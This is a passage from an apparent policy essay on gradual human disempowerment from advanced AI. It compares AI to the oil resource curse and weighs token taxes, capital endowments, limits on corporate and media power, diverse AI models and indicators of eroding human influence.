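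Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the evidence from the 53 countries. Most of those countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same years, and Haber and Menaldo hadn't compared the two groups. A later reanalysis by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, which dealt with gaps in the data, supports Andersen and Ross.

The timing suggests that oil protects rulers mainly when the government collects the profits. Taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds might protect them too, because it also moves profits from companies to governments.

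However, Andersen and Ross note that oil seems to keep dictatorships in power but does not, on average, make democracies less democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major producers. The evidence on oil is fairly reassuring for an established democracy.

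Norway is the most encouraging example. Its oil fund has grown to more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country is still a strong democracy. But Norway had honest officials, working courts and an active press before it found oil. It also gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so its government still needs Norwegians to work, and no other oil state shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

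### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the oil argument to AI and called the result the "intelligence curse". They argue that states and companies invest in people because they need them, so if AI earns the money, investing in people no longer brings a return. For example, parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have less reason to fund schools.

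Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil states still need people to run ministries and serve in the army. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

Unlike an oil field, which stays valuable when somebody finds another one, an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases something better or cheaper. OpenAI's share of the business market halved in about a year and a half. If competition keeps prices low, AI companies may have little profit for anyone to live off. The gains could then go to customers, or to the owners of things AI needs and can't copy, such as land.

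Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat ruled each throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect most plots early and use autonomous drones against an uprising.

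Other economic writing is less gloomy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI will enlarge the tax base, so governments could spend more on education, health and infrastructure without raising tax rates. But the intelligence curse is the concern that governments may not want to look after people even if they can afford to. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (an unlikely but very bad outcome).

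### Taxing AI while governments still want to

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for research on a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. With a 10% tax, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it billed. The customer's country would collect the tax even if the data centre was elsewhere, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax while they still have an incentive to care for their citizens.

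They overstate the parallel with oil, claiming that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with Oman's record on child deaths. Their worry about revenue is better founded. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from wages:

maximum wage tax revenue / national income = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

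Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and α is 40%, roughly the United States' current share, wage taxes can raise at most 37.5% of national income. That maximum falls to 16.7% if α rises to 80%, and to 4.8% if α rises to 95%.

A token tax would be hard to enforce. AI companies could underreport tokens, and models that reason before answering produce many tokens that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers first try to verify the count from outside. If that fails, the AI company would pay a standard rate for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its text. Only the last method would work today, and companies would resist it to protect their intellectual property. Companies that run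 open models on their own computers could escape the tax. The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

The tax would apply only to final consumers, so it would miss the most important case. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would buy tokens as a business expense and pay no tax on them, even though it is replacements like this that would shrink tax revenue from wages.

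Passing the tax early wouldn't guarantee that it lasted. Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing it in once AI profits become very large, to protect innovation. By then, a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax or keep the money. A token tax would also give the state a financial interest in higher AI sales, much as the tobacco settlement gave American states an interest in cigarette sales.

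### Living on capital

Davidson argues that people who lose their wages will live on capital instead. Duvenaud replies that if they lost their capital, they couldn't go back to work, which seems right. The state may be no more likely to stop protecting property than it is today, but if it did, people would have nothing to fall back on. In the three-system model, wages help make the recovery rate positive.

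Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with the best advice. Davidson took this as a reason to expect economic power to concentrate among those allowed to invest. In the same exchange, Davidson said many people would own capital, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects that only a small fraction will.

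To spread ownership, the essay suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. But the endowments would have to be large. At a return of 4%, an income of $20,000 a year requires $500,000 per person, and even Norway's sovereign wealth fund would pay only about $12,000 per person a year.

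Alaska has run a version of this since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The fund held $83 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), or more than $110,000 per resident. The dividend that year was $1,000.

The dividend is small partly because politicians set its size. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of it while the state was running large deficits. Legislators sued, but the state's supreme court ruled that the fund's income is subject to the normal appropriation and veto process, according to Justia's *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017). Before the ruling in August 2017, the governor and legislators had agreed to set the next dividend at $1,100, far less than the traditional formula would have paid, according to Anchorage Daily News (2017). In May 2026 the legislature cut the governor's proposed dividend from $3,700 to $1,200 and used some of the savings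 for schools and infrastructure, as Alaska Landmine's *The Sunday Minefield* (2026) reports.

That may have been a good use of the money, and Alaskans can vote out legislators who disagree with them. But it shows that a fund set up by one generation doesn't guarantee an income to the next. Davidson's endowments would belong to individuals, which should make them harder to cut than a dividend that competes with schools for money in every budget. A government could still tax the endowments heavily or freeze the accounts of its opponents.

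### Weakening the links

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes "firewalls" between the economy, politics and culture, including limits on corporate political speech, capital controls, and cultural institutions that govern themselves. These would create friction, but Sahoo argues that they would stop failures from feeding back.

The three-system model gives a rough idea of what such firewalls could achieve. Suppose each system recovers at 0.30 a year and each of the six links does harm at 0.20 a year, so that misalignment keeps growing. Weakening the economy's links has these long-run effects:

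| Change | Loop gain | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.33 | Doubles every 6.9 years |
| Halve the economy's effect on the state | 1.22 | Doubles every 11 years |
| Remove the economy's effect on the state | 1.08 | Doubles every 29 years |
| Also remove its effect on the information system | 0.67 | Halves every 6.9 years |

Removing one link isn't enough in this model, because damage can still travel through the information system. Weakening all six links by a fifth would help about as much as removing one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern suggests that several modest limits could work as well as one drastic ban. The model also assumes that every link only does harm. Real links also carry some repairs, so cutting one will help less and may make things worse.

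#### Limits on corporate election spending

Limits on corporate political spending weaken the link from the economy to the state. The best evidence comes from Gilens and colleagues, who found that states cut corporate taxes slightly after the Supreme Court struck down their bans on such spending. But limits don't reduce governments' need for investment, and companies can move money into lobbying.

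Such bans also restrict speech. *Citizens United* began with a nonprofit that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton. A ban broad enough to stop chemical companies could also stop environmental groups and unions, which often organise as corporations. Newspapers would need an exemption, which would give rich companies another reason to buy newspapers. In the United States, a ban would also require the Supreme Court to overturn *Citizens United* or a constitutional amendment.

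#### Rules on media ownership

Limits on how many media outlets one person can own weaken the link from the economy to the information system, and from there to the state. In Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation, one owner of all three cable news channels could have moved the vote almost twice as far as an owner of Fox News alone, which suggests that such limits might matter. In Peru, Montesinos would have had an easier job if he had needed to bribe only one television owner.

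But small outlets can be poor, which makes them easier to buy or intimidate. Channel N stayed independent partly because it belonged to a financially healthy newspaper company. Governments can also use ownership rules against broadcasters, as Peru's government did when it used a ban on foreign owners to take Channel 2 from Baruch Ivcher. A rule meant to protect the information system can therefore give the state power over it, which is the danger in Kulveit and colleagues' second case.

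#### Separating AI suppliers from platforms

A law could stop companies that sell AI models from also owning social media sites or search engines. This would weaken another link from the economy to the information system, since an AI company couldn't use its own platform to promote its views on AI policy or bury criticism.

Nobody has tested this for AI, but there is a precedent in American railway law. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over a competitor's. Three years later the Supreme Court let them carry coal from companies whose shares they owned, which made the rule easy to avoid. A similar law for AI would have to cover subsidiaries and exclusive contracts.

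Separation could make products worse, because a search engine may work better if its engineers also build its AI model. If every platform then bought the same outside model, separation would also leave a common cause in place.

#### Diverse models in critical uses

Requiring institutions to use different AI models in areas such as welfare or lending makes them less likely to make the same mistake. This reduces a common cause but doesn't cut a link. Under one version, people refused by one model could appeal to a different one. Suppose each model wrongly refuses 5% of eligible people, and a fifth of those mistakes come from a shared cause while the rest are independent. Both models would then refuse about 1.2% of eligible people, so the appeal would correct roughly three quarters of the errors.

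The second chance would also help people who aren't eligible. If each model wrongly accepts 5% of them and again shares a fifth of its mistakes with the other, at least one would accept about 9%. Agencies would also have to pay for two systems and audit both for discrimination. Research on algorithmic monoculture has found that buying from two companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The rule should therefore limit shared errors, measured on real cases, instead of setting a minimum number of suppliers.

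### Noticing slow erosion

Governments may not adopt any of these remedies in time. Sahoo calls the problem "policy myopia", meaning that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow changes that do more harm. AI systems that choose news to attract attention make emotional, short-term issues look more urgent. Each emergency also takes money and experts away from prevention, so agencies gradually lose the ability to plan, and they hand more decisions to AI. Sahoo expects these systems to keep applying the values of the time they were built, with nobody left who has the skill or standing to change them.

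In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, not on data from any government. The argument also casts doubt on Sahoo's own remedies, which include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, because a government too short-sighted to fund prevention is unlikely to protect a budget for it.

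Governments sometimes act on slow harms, as American states eventually did on smoking, helped by researchers' ability to count the deaths. Regular statistics on human influence might help in the same way, because a new figure every month can turn a slow change into news, as the unemployment rate does.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of indicators, but few of them have good data behind them yet.

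| Indicator | Data available |
| --- | --- |
| Workers' share of national income | Long official records; about 60% in the United States for over a century |
| AI's share of national income | National accounts don't separate it from other capital |
| Major company decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys show which companies use AI, but not what it decides |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by people | No general count |
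| Complexity of legislation | Researchers can estimate it from published laws |
| AI's role in lobbying | US disclosures show spending, but not how lobbyists use AI |

Some of these are weak measures even with good data. For example, a law may be complex because it makes sensible exceptions. Drago and Laine suggest a simpler indicator, the sources of government revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share rose towards the roughly 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

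Most of these indicators track one system at a time, so they could all worsen together because of a common cause. Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of feedback loops, which requires measuring how the systems affect each other. For instance, researchers could check whether legislators vote with large companies more often after wages fall as a share of income in their district, compared with legislators from similar districts where that share didn't fall. The United States already publishes votes, wages and lobbying totals, so such a study wouldn't need new kinds of data.

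### Who would pass the remedies

Most of these remedies need a government willing to act against powerful interests, including its own. Legislators who owe their seats to corporate money have little reason to limit it, and neither does a government that controls most of the media have much reason to break them up, though its successor may, as in Hungary. The remedies are therefore easiest to pass before a loop gets strong, but there is less visible harm then to justify them.

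Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost to a limit, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries that adopt strict limits when others don't might also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least power.

Some remedies don't need a captured government's cooperation. A bank or newspaper can choose models with different errors without waiting for a law. Another jurisdiction can sometimes help, as when new EU rules led Meta and Google to drop political ads before Hungary's election.

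Davidson, like Kulveit and colleagues, also suggests giving people AI delegates to represent their political interests. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill and warn a nurse about the clause that affects her job, and it wouldn't need permission from the legislators who wrote the bill. But if the few companies that dominate the market for AI models also supplied the delegates, people would depend on those companies for political advice, including advice on how to regulate them.
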